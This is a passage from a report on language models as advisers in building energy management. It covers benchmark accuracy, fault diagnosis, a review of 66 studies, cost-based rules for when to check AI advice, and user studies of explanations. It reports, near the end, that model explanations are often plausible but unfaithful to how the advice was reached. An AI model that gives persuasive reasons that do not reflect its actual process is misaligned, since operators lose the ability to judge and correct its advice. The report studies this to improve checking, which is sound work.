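He and Jazizadeh instead tested tasks in which the model had measurements to work with. Their prototype ran on GPT-4o and could read meter data, write and run short programs, look up a tariff and switch simulated devices. It answered 120 questions about each of four real homes, two in Texas and two in New York, using one month of data from each. The researchers worked out the correct answers by hand and gave one point for a right answer, half a point for a partly right one and none for a wrong one.

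| Type of question | Example | Answers scored | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Store or recall a preference for the fan setting | 60 | 97% |
| Device status and control | Turn off all kitchen appliances | 100 | 86% |
| Energy analysis | Report last month's electricity use | 100 | 77% |
| Scheduling | Start the coffee maker at seven | 80 | 74% |
| Cost | Work out last month's spending on air conditioning | 80 | 49% |

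The model was again weakest on cost questions, although it called the right tools in more than 90% of cases for every type of question, so most of the errors arose after it had found the right data. The tariff had a higher price from 5 to 8 p.m., a discount for charging a car at night and a credit for solar power sent to the grid. Suppose, using invented prices, that electricity costs 10 cents per kWh normally and 30 cents at the evening peak, and that an air conditioner used 300 kWh in a month, 90 of them at the peak. The correct cost is $21 + $27 = $48. A model that multiplies all 300 kWh by the normal price gets $30, which looks just as plausible.

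The 49% score for cost answers is hard to interpret because partly right answers earned half points. It could mean that about half the answers were right and half wrong, or that nearly all were partly right. A partly right figure may be as useless as a wrong one to someone preparing a budget.

Average accuracy was between 77% and 80% in all four homes, which He and Jazizadeh take as a sign that the design works across buildings. The sample is narrow for that conclusion, since each home was a single-family house with solar panels, an electric car, and 10 to 18 meters. The test provides little evidence about much harder cases, such as an office building with thousands of badly named data points.

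### Diagnosing faults

GPT-3.5, one of the oldest models, has the highest score for fault diagnosis after fine-tuning. Neubauer and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it to identify faults in air-handling units from operating data. This raised its accuracy from 29.5% to nearly 100% on RP-1312, a benchmark from an ASHRAE research project. The fine-tuned model also scored above 98% on data from other air-handling units that was not used in training.

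That ability did not extend to other equipment. Zhang and colleagues had to fine-tune the model again for each type to reach similar accuracy on chillers and on variable-air-volume units, which regulate airflow to individual rooms. None of the 66 studies that Neubauer and colleagues reviewed covers heat pumps, whose faults appear in different measurements and during events such as defrosting. A model trained on air-handling units could give a fluent but physically wrong explanation of a heat pump.

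The fine-tuned model could also name the right fault but get its causes wrong. The name alone earns full marks on a benchmark, but the technician's next step often depends on the cause. In the leaking-valve example, a model might correctly report unwanted heat from the heating coil but wrongly attribute it to the controller calling for heat. The technician would then waste time adjusting a controller that was already signalling the valve to close.

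Even if a model scores well on a benchmark, the share of its fault reports that are right also depends on how common faults are. Suppose a model judges 98% of leaking valves and 98% of sound valves correctly, and that 20 of the 1,000 valves in a portfolio of buildings leak. The model will correctly report about 20 leaks and wrongly report about 20 more in sound valves, so only half of its leak reports will be right. If half the valves leaked, 98% would be right.

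Models can do fairly well without fine-tuning if someone prepares reference material for them. Deng and colleagues, also in the review, combined GPT-4o with retrieved documents and diagnostic rules mined from operating data, and reached 89.1% on records from a real office building. That was the best result among five models, and the test covered only one building. Someone also has to keep the rules and documents up to date.

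### What sixty-six studies amount to

The September 2026 review is the broadest survey of this evidence. On 1 April 2026, its researchers searched Scopus, an index of academic publications, for work published since 2023 on language models in HVAC and building energy. They found 142 records and kept the 66 studies that reported their own results on a relevant task. Of these, 32 dealt with energy modelling, 15 with control, 9 with fault diagnosis, 7 with comfort and 3 with forecasting energy demand.

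They then rated how close each study had come to practical use. "Ready-now" required sustained or repeated use in normal building operation, on a clearly limited task and under human oversight. "Near-term" meant a study had shown the idea was feasible in its intended role, but more field testing or other work remained. "Research-only" covered the rest. No study was ready now, three were near-term and 63 were research-only.

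Four papers reported pilots, which are short trials in real buildings with measured results. They cover only three trials, because two of the papers report the same office experiment, in which a model adjusted the air conditioning. Those two papers are also near-term. The third near-term paper tested a system that extracts information from building documents. The system improved extraction by about 30% on documents from 13 real buildings. No study reported sustained use.

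No study was rated "ready-now", which was almost unavoidable because the rating required a report of sustained use and no study included one. The search also excluded preprints and company demonstrations, so a commercial tool could be working well or failing in hundreds of buildings without being counted. One person assigned all the ratings, with no second rater for comparison. The finding therefore describes the peer-reviewed evidence up to March 2026. A vendor who claims better results may be right but should be able to provide evidence.

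The tests behind these results were weak. Only 36 of the 66 studies used any real data or source material. Thirteen went beyond simulations and old records, and nine of those were laboratory studies, most of which had participants or experts rate the output. Of the 15 studies on control, where errors directly affect occupants and equipment, 12 took place entirely in simulation.

Neubauer and colleagues consider five uses worth trying if a person reviews the results: tidying up sensor names, answering questions from manuals, drafting energy models, explaining what a conventional controller is doing, and training technicians. In most of these, the person can check the output against a source before anything in the building changes. For short-term forecasts of energy demand and for fast control, they recommend conventional numerical methods, which have a longer track record and are easier to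 verify.

### Different answers, and models of the wrong building

A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, with more likely words coming up more often, so the same question can produce different advice each time. The review cites a system by Xiao and Xu in which several cooperating programs based on language models proposed energy improvements, and their recommendations varied between runs. Most studies ran their tests only once. Neubauer and colleagues conclude that results from single runs systematically overstate how reliable the systems are.

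A single run also can't show whether a model's errors are random or consistent. Suppose two models each score 70% on a set of yes-or-no questions about valves. Model A has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly each time it is asked. Model B always answers the same 70% of the questions correctly and gets the rest wrong. If an operator asks model A each question five times, all five answers will agree only about 17% of the time, and taking the majority answer raises accuracy to 84%. Model B will give the same answer all five times, so its accuracy stays at 70%. Repeating a question can therefore help an operator find unstable answers, but it won't reveal a mistake the model makes every time, such as reading a valve's command signal as its measured position.

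Energy modelling researchers often count a file as a success if the simulation runs, but a file that runs can still describe the building incorrectly. Zhang and colleagues describe four cooperating agents that met this standard every time, producing working EnergyPlus files and cutting an expert's work from four hours to nine minutes. Neubauer and colleagues found that few studies compared the generated models with measured energy use or tested them in live buildings.

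An error in a building's size can lead to a bad decision. Suppose an engineer asks a language model for an energy model of a 5,000 m² school and gets one of a 4,000 m² school. Energy use per square metre will look normal, so a quick comparison with similar schools won't reveal the error. But the predicted saving from new windows will be about 20% too low. If the engineer divides a contractor's quote for the real school by that saving, the payback period will be 25% too long, and the school may reject a good project.

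Comparing the simulation with the school's energy bills would help but would not be enough. If the file also has the heating running too many hours a day, the two errors could cancel and the total could match the bills almost exactly. The engineer also needs to compare the floor area, schedules and equipment in the file with the drawings and the actual building.

### What tests of older models can predict

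Most of these scores belong to older models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were the most common in the review, the fault-diagnosis result comes from GPT-3.5, and all the models in the 2025 retrofit test date from February 2025 or earlier. An energy manager cannot tell from these scores how a 2026 model would do on the same 400 homes or 480 household questions. It may well do better, especially in calculation, and the fact that Grok 3 picked the cheapest retrofit does not establish that a newer model would. A high score on a general mathematics test would not show that the newer model handles tariffs or coil valves correctly either.

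Some causes of error do not depend on the model's ability. No model can determine whether a heating coil's valve leaks without the air temperatures on both sides of the coil. A better model also cannot correct for a sensor that reads two degrees too high without another measurement to compare it with.

The most relevant accuracy figure would come from the manager's own buildings. Neubauer and colleagues recommend testing a system on real building data before using it, and the manager could do this with past work orders that have a confirmed cause. The sample will usually be small, though. If a model correctly diagnoses 27 of 30 old faults, it scores 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 98%. The old faults would also have to resemble the new ones, and their recorded causes would have to be kept out of the documents the model can search. Providers sometimes update their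 models without notice, so the result can go out of date even if the manager changes nothing.

### When no correct answer is available

Many decisions, such as which of two buildings to renovate first, have no answer key. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose judging recommendations on such decisions by how far they hold up when the circumstances change. They call this epistemic warrant, after the philosophical term for what turns a true belief into knowledge.

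Vardi and Sedoc define four levels of warrant for a recommendation. A recommendation has no warrant if nothing supports it in the situation described. It has conditional warrant if it is sound for that situation in general but not for some more specific version of it. It has basic warrant if it holds in every reasonable specific version, and strong warrant if it also holds in reasonable broader or related situations. Nobody can observe warrant directly, so they estimate it from how a model behaves in four sets of tests. The table applies these tests to an example in which an energy manager asks whether to raise the supply-air setpoint or test the heating valve, and the model recommends raising the setpoint.

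| Test | What changes | Example for the air-handling unit | Result if the model switches to the other option |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing | Ask the same question ten more times | No warrant |
| T1 | Only the wording | Swap the two options, or ask which is worse | No warrant |
| T2 | The situation becomes more specific | Add that air warms across the heating coil while the valve's signal is 0% | Conditional warrant |
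| T3 | The situation becomes broader or shifts to a related one | Ask about any unit that uses more energy than expected | Basic warrant |

A recommendation that never changes gets strong warrant. The tests run in order, so doing well on T3 cannot make up for a failure on T0.

Vardi and Sedoc tested seven language models on choices between two options in everyday life and in management. Another language model wrote the variations, and each recommendation needed about 30 extra queries. On 100 questions, the number of recommendations with no warrant ranged from 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 81 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. People tended to agree with each other more on recommendations with more warrant, and this link was statistically significant for six of the seven models. Rewording the question (T1) added information about human agreement for most models, while the broader situations (T3) added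 little.

For another 40 questions, subject experts had written or reviewed the intended level of warrant in advance. The tests matched that level exactly on 30% to 60% of the questions, depending on the model. More encouragingly, on questions where the experts preferred one option, the model had picked that option whenever the tests gave its recommendation any warrant. But those questions were designed to have a defensible answer, and people can agree and still be wrong.

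T2 could work well in the leaking-valve example. If a competent model is told that air warms across the coil while the valve is commanded shut, it should switch from recommending a higher setpoint to recommending a test of the valve. The first recommendation is then warranted only conditionally, and the manager learns which fact to check, which is more useful than a general warning that the advice may be wrong.

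The outcome changes if the manager asks only whether to raise the setpoint or leave it alone. Raising it reduces the cooling by 3 degrees whether or not the valve leaks. A model could therefore recommend raising it in every variation, and its advice would have strong warrant even if a leak continued. The tests compare only the options in the question, which don't include repairing the valve.

Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that the tests can only sample the possible variations, and that missing an important one can make the warrant look stronger than it is. They also acknowledge that a "stubborn" model that never changes its recommendation would get strong warrant for everything, including its mistakes. They suggest letting decision-makers add variations from their own knowledge, which would be more useful to an operator who already suspects the valve than to one who has never thought of it.

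There is also a correct answer to whether the valve leaks, and a technician can find it by testing the valve, but not by asking the model thirty more questions. The warrant tests suit decisions that can't be settled by such a measurement, like the choice between two renovations. If the model reverses its recommendation there, the reversal can show the manager which fact about the buildings to establish before committing the money.

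## Whether to check: a decision rule and what professionals do

Neubauer and colleagues list a document-search tool for buildings that answers in 5 to 20 seconds. Finding the relevant page in a manual takes minutes, and testing a valve may take an hour. An energy manager who checked every answer would lose much of the time the model saves, so it helps to know which answers are worth checking.

### When a check pays

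Suppose the manager would act on the advice if nobody checked it. Whether a check pays then depends on six quantities:

- p, the chance that the advice is wrong
- L, the loss from acting on wrong advice
- B, the benefit of acting on right advice
- c, the cost of the check
- d, the chance that the check catches wrong advice
- f, the chance that the check wrongly rejects right advice

The manager follows the advice only if it passes the check. Otherwise the manager drops it, which leaves the building as it was and counts as zero.

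| The advice is | Chance | Result of accepting unchecked | Average result of checking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 − p | B | (1 − f)·B − c |
| Wrong | p | −L | −(1 − d)·L − c |

Weighting each row by its chance and subtracting the third column from the fourth gives the average gain from checking:

gain = p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·B − c

The check therefore pays when

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·B

The left side is the average loss the check prevents. The right side is the cost of the check plus the value of the good advice it rejects.

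In an invented example, a model recommends a new control sequence for an air-handling unit, and the advice has a 20% chance of being wrong. Right advice is worth €1,000, and wrong advice costs €3,000 in wasted energy and a contractor's visit. A technician's one-hour check costs €60 and would catch 90% of wrong advice but mistakenly reject 5% of right advice. The check prevents an average loss of 0.2 × 0.9 × €3,000 = €540. It costs €60 for the technician's time plus an average of 0.8 × 0.05 × €1,000 = €40 for right advice rejected, or €100 in total, so checking gains €440 on average.

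The manager can reach this conclusion with rough figures. If the other figures stay the same, the check is worthwhile whenever the advice is wrong more than 4% of the time, and most error rates in published tests on building tasks are far higher. The check would still be worthwhile if it caught only one error in five.

Badly underestimating the error rate can change the answer, though. If a vendor's brochure promises 98% accuracy and the manager enters 2% for p, the two sides become €54 and €109, and under the rule the manager would skip a check that the true error rate of 20% would justify. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often a person should confirm the work of an AI agent on a task with many steps, cautions that optimistic benchmark claims can lead people to check less or stop checking.

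The rule also undervalues a check that shows what to do instead. An operator who tests the heating valve and finds a leak avoids a bad setpoint change and also learns what to repair. If the repair is worth €2,000 and nobody would otherwise have found the leak, the left side rises from €540 to 0.2 × 0.9 × €5,000 = €900.

On the other hand, a check is worth nothing if no possible result would change what the manager does next, such as testing a valve that a contractor will replace tomorrow anyway. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), seven language models had to decide whether to test an unreliable partner before depending on it. Skipping the test was the best choice in 32 of the 74 scenarios. In one of those 32, the test cost 0.30 units and reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models ran it. Because the study tested models, it does not show how often people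 make this mistake, but it does show that checking can be wasteful even when the adviser is unreliable.

### Trying the advice instead

Some advice is easy to undo. Suppose the manager can run the new sequence on one unit for two days, watch it closely and restore the old one if the rooms become uncomfortable. If the trial cuts the loss from wrong advice to €50, the technician's check prevents an average loss of 0.2 × 0.9 × €50 = €9, far less than the €100 on the other side of the comparison. Even if the advice were certain to be wrong, the check would save €45 and cost €60, so the manager should skip it and start the trial.

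The low figure applies only if someone would notice the harm within two days and restoring the old sequence would undo it. In the leaking-valve example, raising the setpoint reduced the cooling, so a trial would have looked like a success while the hot water kept leaking. If a coil freezes and bursts on the first cold night, restoring the old setting won't repair it. An owner can't test advice to buy a heat pump with a two-day trial.

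The rule uses average losses, so it suits decisions about energy bills better than decisions that could injure someone. *When Should Users Check?* counts only time as a loss, and it proposes that future work explore mandatory confirmation of high-stakes actions, however accurate the system seems. In a building, those actions might include anything that affects smoke control, frost protection or laboratory ventilation.

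### The person who would otherwise reject

A cautious operator may ignore the model's advice unless something confirms it. This operator never loses money on wrong advice but also never gains from right advice, so the purpose of a check is to rescue the right advice. It pays when

(1 − p)·(1 − f)·B > c + p·(1 − d)·L

The left side is the benefit of correct advice that passes the check. The right side is the cost of the check plus the loss from wrong advice that passes it, which the operator would have avoided by ignoring all the advice. With the figures above, €760 exceeds €120, so the cautious operator should check too and would gain €640.

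The best choice depends on the size of the possible loss. The table shows the average result of each choice for different losses, with the other figures held constant.

| Loss from wrong advice | Accept unchecked | Reject unchecked | Check first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | €790 | €0 | €699 | Accept |
| €3,000 | €200 | €0 | €640 | Check |
| €10,000 | −€1,200 | €0 | €500 | Check |
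| €50,000 | −€9,200 | €0 | −€300 | Reject |

This check is the best choice for losses between about €560 and €35,000. For smaller losses it costs more than it saves, and for larger ones the one error in ten that the technician misses is too expensive. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), a paper on AI agents deciding whether to act on stored information, proves that an imperfect test is the best choice only within a middle range of losses, if at all. If the test never errs, the upper limit disappears, provided that the test costs less than (1 − p) times the cost of abstaining. Here abstaining means losing the €1,000 benefit, so a perfect test would be worth up to €800 however large the possible loss.

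A second test can catch wrong advice that the first one misses. Suppose the manager facing a €50,000 loss orders a second test of the same quality whenever the advice passes the first, and acts only if it passes both. If the tests err independently, 1% of wrong advice passes both, instead of the 10% that passes one, and the average result rises from −€300 to about €515. But if both tests rely on the same faulty sensor, the second will repeat the first one's mistake, and the manager will have paid for a test that catches nothing more.

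### Limited time, and who pays

An operator with a full list of alarms doesn't have time for every worthwhile check. *PA-User* (2026), a simulation of people using AI-generated content, gives each simulated user a limited budget of effort and three options: accept an item, verify it or discard it. The choice depends on the user's trust, the stakes and the effort left. *PA-User* assumes these influences, so it is not evidence that people behave this way, but the limit on effort is realistic. An operator with one free hour should compare gains per hour. Four 15-minute checks that gain €150 each are a better use of that hour than a single one-hour check that gains €440.

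Advice can also make decisions less accurate by making it reasonable to stop checking. Suppose half the valves in some group leak, a wrong decision about a valve costs €250, and a test that is always right costs €60. Without advice, guessing would cost €125 per valve on average, so the operator tests every valve and is always right. If a model's advice is right 80% of the time, following it unchecked costs an average of 0.2 × €250 = €50 per valve, less than the test. The operator therefore stops testing and saves €10 per valve on average, but is wrong about one valve in five.

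*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) presents a mathematical model of this kind of situation, in which a person receives AI advice and then decides what further information to pay for. Because the advice changes that purchase, it can raise or lower the quality of the final decision. This measure of quality excludes the cost of the information, so the operator in the example is better off overall even though the decisions are worse.

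That holds only if the same party pays for the test and for the mistake. A maintenance contractor on a fixed fee pays for the technician's hour, while the building's owner pays for the wasted heat. L may therefore be close to zero for the contractor, and if it is, no error rate makes checking worthwhile. An owner who wants checks will have to pay for them or require them.

### The checks available in a building

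Building staff can choose from at least six kinds of check. The times in the table are rough guesses for a single air-handling unit, and actual times will vary a good deal.

| Check | Staff time | Independence from the model | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model again | Under a minute | Lowest | Mistakes the model makes every time |
| Opening the manual | 5–20 minutes | High | Differences between the manual and the unit as it is now |
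| Reading the trend log | 10–30 minutes | Medium to high | Sensor errors, and commands mistaken for measurements |
| Calculation or simulation | 10 minutes to several days | Low to high, depending on who supplies the inputs | Wrong assumptions about the building |
| Physical test | 30 minutes to half a day | Highest | Faults that come and go |
| Staged trial | A few hours, spread over days or weeks | High | Faults that the controls compensate for |

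Opening the manual means finding the page in the manufacturer's document. Reading a passage the model quotes is quicker, but the quotation may be wrong or come from another unit's manual. The manual describes how the equipment should work, so it can show what a fault code means but not whether a particular valve leaks.

A trend log shows what the unit did, but it is a fully independent check on the model's advice only if the model did not use the same data. If it did, a faulty sensor will mislead both the model and the operator. The operator can still use the log to catch other errors, such as the model misreading the log or making up a reading.

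Among checks, calculations vary most in how independent they are of the model. An engineer who works out a payback period from the contractor's quote and a year of bills has an estimate separate from the model's. If the model supplied the floor area, the operating hours and the saving, the spreadsheet will reproduce any mistakes in them. In work with many steps, it is better to check such inputs early, because confirming the floor area before running the simulation avoids redoing everything that depends on it.

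A physical test changes something and measures the response, as in the leaking-valve example. Using a portable thermometer also makes the test independent of the BMS sensors. Software can do some of this work. Pritoni, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *From fault-detection to automated fault correction*, installed automatic correction routines in four buildings. One routine deliberately disturbs a control loop that keeps overshooting, measures the response and calculates better controller settings. A similar routine could close heating valves at night and record the temperatures, so that someone would need only a few minutes to read the results.

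Automatic checks against fixed limits take even less effort. For electricity grids, *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) proposes a design in which a "verification gate" compares every result with physical and operational limits before the operator sees it. In a building, the same check would stop a recommended supply-air temperature of 61 °C. But it would have let through the 16 °C setpoint in the leaking-valve example, because that value is normal even though the remedy was wrong.

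All of these checks take more work when nobody can tell which unit the advice is about. *Why AI Trust Breaks Down in Operational Environments*, a practitioner's opinion piece in the trade press, describes an air-handling unit that has one name in the alarm, a similar name in the maintenance records and a third in the digital building model. An AI assistant recommends immediate action, and it may be right, but no one can quickly confirm that all three records refer to the same machine. The article gives no data on how common this is. If staff label units consistently, every later check takes less work.

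### Why asking the model again proves little

Asking a model "are you sure?" is quick but probably won't reveal a consistent mistake, because the reply comes from the same training and usually from the same conversation. A reply that confirms the diagnosis is therefore not an independent second opinion, even though it feels like one.

Bayes' rule, which gives the updated chance of an error after new evidence, shows that the model's confirmation lowers that chance only slightly. Suppose again that the advice has a 20% chance of being wrong, and that the model, when asked a second time, withdraws 20% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. These rates are invented, as are those for the technician's test beside them.

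| Check that the advice has passed | Wrong advice that passes | Right advice that passes | Remaining chance that the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model again | 80% | 95% | 17% |
| Technician's test | 10% | 95% | 3% |

The technician's test brings the chance of an error below 4%, the level at which another such test would pay for itself. Asking the model again hardly changes that chance, so the technician's test would still gain about €370. At these rates, asking again would gain about €80 by itself, because it costs almost nothing and catches a few errors. The danger is that the manager treats it as a replacement for the test.

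*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes a system that uses other software to check model-written text. The model does not check itself because, according to earlier work that the paper cites but did not test, self-checking inherits the biases that cause hallucinations. The system uses fixed rules to compare identifiers, dates and other structured values with the source. The equivalent for a building would be a short program that looks up every sensor name and reading in a reply and flags those that do not match the BMS.

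A second prompt is more useful for planning a check than for replacing one. The manager can ask the model which measurement would prove the diagnosis wrong, and then take it.

### What people do at work

Brief searches found no field study of how people check a language model's advice in building operation, factory maintenance, electricity-grid control rooms or process plants. Such studies may exist, but for now nobody can reliably estimate how often a chief engineer checks the manual before acting on a model's answer, or how many errors that catches.

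Studies of AI assistants in building and energy management have measured things other than whether users check the advice. One of them, *Data-driven and distributed governance of building facilities management using decentralized autonomous organization* (2026), gave users of an AI assistant for facilities management a questionnaire with statements such as "I felt very confident using the AI assistant". A user could agree with that statement whether they verified every recommendation or none.

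Two factory studies have the same limitation. In *Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (2024), 13 operators and managers at two factories tried an assistant running on GPT-3.5. Researchers interviewed those at one factory, while those at the other worked through set tasks and commented in an online survey. *FactoryLLM* (2026) tested an assistant that could search about 600 pages of manuals on 30 maintenance questions and scored its replies with automatic metrics. It did not study how technicians decide whether to believe those replies.

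Process plants have at least been studied in simulation. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) divided 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups with different kinds of support, including AI, and had them respond to alarms in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The AI may not have been a language model, and mistakes in a simulator do no damage.

Even laboratory researchers have often recorded whether people accepted an AI's answer but not whether they checked it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier experiments by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance. A maze-solving experiment in its table measured whether people accepted wrong predictions, and a product-research experiment measured whether they adopted an answer the AI had made up. An experiment it classes as measuring verification recorded how many errors people detected,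 but that count does not show what they did to detect them.

The closest record of everyday use comes from computer networking. Nakamura and Eguchi (2026), in *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?*, gave a chatbot to 105 engineers who were building and running a large temporary network for a trade exhibition in Japan in 2025. The chatbot, which used GPT-4.1, could search design documents, read work tickets and run commands on the network's devices, but the researchers blocked it from changing settings.

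Over two weeks the engineers received 4,007 replies and rated 389 of them. They rated 68.1% of those helpful and the rest faulty. Replies about the current status of devices got positive ratings more often (47 of 61) than replies about the cause of a problem (27 of 46). The engineers left the other 90% of replies unrated, and they may have been more likely to rate a striking success or failure.

These ratings record what the engineers believed about the replies. An engineer who accepted a false explanation and never discovered the error would have rated the reply helpful or left it unrated. Some errors were easy to discover. When one participant asked for the tickets assigned to an organisation, the reply listed only tickets that did not exist, which anyone could confirm in the ticket system. The devices rejected 213 of the chatbot's 1,427 commands because of syntax errors. A plausible but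 wrong reason for a slow connection would have been harder to notice.

The data are chat histories, which do not include tests run outside the chat, such as commands typed into a router, so nobody can calculate how many replies the engineers checked or how many errors they caught. Networks also give quicker feedback than buildings, since a connection usually works or fails within seconds of a change.

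A general search for direct observations of checking in other professions found only self-reports. The search did not cover medicine or software development separately. Self-reports are weak evidence because people may remember the checks they made better than the ones they skipped.

### What operators did with older fault alerts

Building operators were getting automated advice from FDD tools before language models were available. The alerts from these tools are a useful comparison because someone has to decide whether to believe a diagnosis and act on it. The comparison is loose, since a rule-based alert is short and repetitive, while a language model writes a tailored argument and answers follow-up questions.

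According to Pritoni and colleagues, the user of an FDD tool has to narrow down the possible causes with more data analysis or an on-site inspection. They write in their introduction that this dependence on people "often results in delay or inaction", but give no measured rate. They also cite a median energy saving of 9% across the building portfolios of leading FDD users, so some operators do act.

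Faults in building equipment can last for months. *Analysis of Fault Data Collected from Automated Fault Detection and Diagnostic Products* (Shoukas, Bianchi and Deru, 2020) examined alerts from packaged rooftop units, which heat and cool many smaller commercial buildings. At 42 pharmacies in Washington State, the fault detection system reported damper faults on consecutive days in 37 of the 114 units with economizers. In 12 of those 37, the fault continued for three months or more.

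The data do not record any corrective action, so they cannot show whether the pharmacies ignored the alerts. A technician may have inspected the damper, found a small deviation and sensibly left it alone. The repair may have been waiting for a part, or the alert may have been false. Shoukas and colleagues point out that a damper slightly outside its expected range may hardly affect performance, and that the alerts did not include the size of the deviation. Without that figure, a manager cannot estimate L and so cannot tell whether a visit would be worth its cost.

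Operators can also learn from misleading labels that checking is a waste of time. At a chain of small shops, most of the alerts labelled as sensor failures came from rooms whose temperature or humidity was outside the setpoint. A technician sent to test the sensor would usually have found nothing wrong with it. The shops' work-order notes might have shown what happened after these alerts, but some were too hard to follow, and others used the same order number for different buildings.

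Interviews suggest that many operators reject advice by default. Markus, Hobson and colleagues (2022), in *Does a knowledge gap contribute to the performance gap?*, showed 11 operations professionals the results of fault detection and energy modelling for their own buildings. Only two expressed interest in changing the controls. The researchers suggest that the others may not have understood the analysis well enough, and that building operation discourages risk. These were stated intentions, and 11 people are too few to estimate a general rate. If the pattern is common, an easy and convincing check would be useful mainly for keeping operators from rejecting good advice.

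A rule can require a response to every alert. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings, uses an FDD program called GSAlink. *GSA Should Establish Goals and Performance Measures* (2018), a Government Accountability Office report to Congress, found the program in use in 81 buildings. Managers and contractors had to address every alert within 30 days, and GSA's central office monitored whether they did. The report gives no figure for how many alerts they addressed in time or how many turned out to be real faults.

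GAO also heard that some contractors were unenthusiastic about the system. Maintenance contracts generally ran for several years at a fixed price, and people in the industry suggested that contractors had no stake in the program's success. In this arrangement, the party that pays for the check is not the one that pays for the mistake. GSA responded with training and regular calls about each building's alerts, and planned to require contractors to use the technology. Better Buildings Solution Center's *Turning Insights into Action*, an announcement for a webinar on FDD, likewise says the benefits depend on a process for turning large numbers of recommendations into repairs.

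A closed work order is weak evidence that anyone made the repair. For *Building Maintenance Contractors Are Not Complying with Their GSA Contracts* (2024), the GSA Office of Inspector General sampled 49 work orders from six federal buildings and found that contractors had not completed 34 of them, according to the trade outlet Facilities Dive. Contractors had marked some of those 34 as complete. The sample was small, the audit followed complaints about contractors, and it did not focus on FDD alerts, so the same share may not apply elsewhere.

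An owner who wants to know whether staff check a model's advice should therefore ask them to record the reading as well as tick a box. For the leaking valve, the work order could list the air temperatures before and after the heating coil, the time, and the command that held the valve shut. A supervisor could compare those entries with the BMS log. After a year, the owner would have a count of how often the model was wrong and how often someone caught the error.

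## Explanations: when they inform and when they only persuade

Language models usually give reasons with their answers. When a manager asks why a unit heats and cools at the same time, the reply usually includes several sentences of explanation. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, attribute this to training on human ratings, because people tend to prefer longer and more detailed replies. A busy operator may judge the advice by these reasons without checking them, because reading them is quicker.

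### Plausible, faithful and checkable reasons

An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to the reader. It is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its advice, and checkable if it names something the reader can test. The table gives an invented example of each for the leaking valve case, in which the model wrongly recommended raising the supply-air setpoint from 13 to 16 °C.

| Property | Explanation | What the manager learns |
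|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Air at 13 °C is colder than the rooms need on a mild day. The unit overcools the air and has to warm it again, so a higher setpoint will save energy. | Nothing about the state of the valve |
| Faithful | The question described simultaneous heating and cooling, and texts about that symptom often recommend a higher setpoint. No temperature readings from this unit influenced the advice. | The advice rests on no measurements from this building |
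| Checkable | If overcooling is the only problem, the air will not warm across the heating coil while its valve is commanded shut. A rise of more than 1.4 °C suggests a leak, which a higher setpoint will not repair. | Which measurement could prove the advice wrong |

The faithful example assumes that the model really produced its advice this way, which nobody could tell from the text. Kim and colleagues point out that even developers find faithfulness extremely hard to judge, especially without access to the model's internals. They also cite earlier studies in which models' explanations were often unfaithful.

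A checkable explanation can be unfaithful too, because the model may have produced its advice first and the test afterwards. That hardly matters to a manager checking this valve, since the temperatures on either side of the coil do not depend on how the model came up with the test. Faithfulness matters more for deciding how to use the model next time. A manager who learns that the model did not use the readings can supply them more prominently or stop using it for such questions.

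Checking a claim helps only if the result would be different if the advice were wrong. An operator can confirm on the BMS in seconds that the setpoint is currently 13 °C, but that would be just as true if the valve were sound.

Many people mistake plausible explanations for faithful ones. Nine of the 16 people Kim and colleagues interviewed thought ChatGPT's replies gave an at least somewhat faithful account of how it had reached its answers. The step-by-step layout convinced some of them, and the sources convinced others. A few participants who knew more about language models disagreed. One said ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

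### Sixteen people thinking aloud

These interviews were part of a study in June 2024, in which the 16 participants thought aloud while using ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o. Each had to answer a general-knowledge question, a question about health or law, and a mathematical problem, none of which concerned buildings. They could send as many messages as they liked and open any sources in the replies, but could not search the web themselves.

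ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases and wrong in 13. Participants agreed with 33 of the right answers and nine of the wrong ones. On a seven-point scale, their confidence averaged 6.15 when they had accepted a wrong answer and 5.97 when they had accepted a right one. The sample is too small for firm statistics, but participants' confidence did not appear to be a useful guide to whether the answer they had accepted was right.

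The participants then retried the same questions with suggested prompts, such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8. Some felt surer because ChatGPT had repeated its answer, which is weak evidence when a model makes the same mistake every time.

Sources were more useful. Over both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT gave them a wrong one, and they had checked sources in 7 of those cases. In one problem, participants had to work out how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and the participant accepted its answer until they found the mistake through a source. Someone could miss a wrong floor area in an otherwise correct payback calculation in the same way.

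In 4 of the 30 cases in which participants looked at sources, they still agreed with a wrong answer.

### The experiment with 308 people

To separate these effects, Kim and colleagues ran an experiment in August 2024 with 308 US adults from an online panel. They registered the design and analysis in advance, which made it harder to select favourable results. Participants had help from a fictional language model called Theta in answering eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil.

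The researchers prepared Theta's replies using ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Half of the replies were wrong, half included an explanation and half included links to three sources. Each participant saw every combination once. Nobody told the participants how accurate Theta was or whether their answers were right.

| Reply included | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Final answers that were right |
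|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

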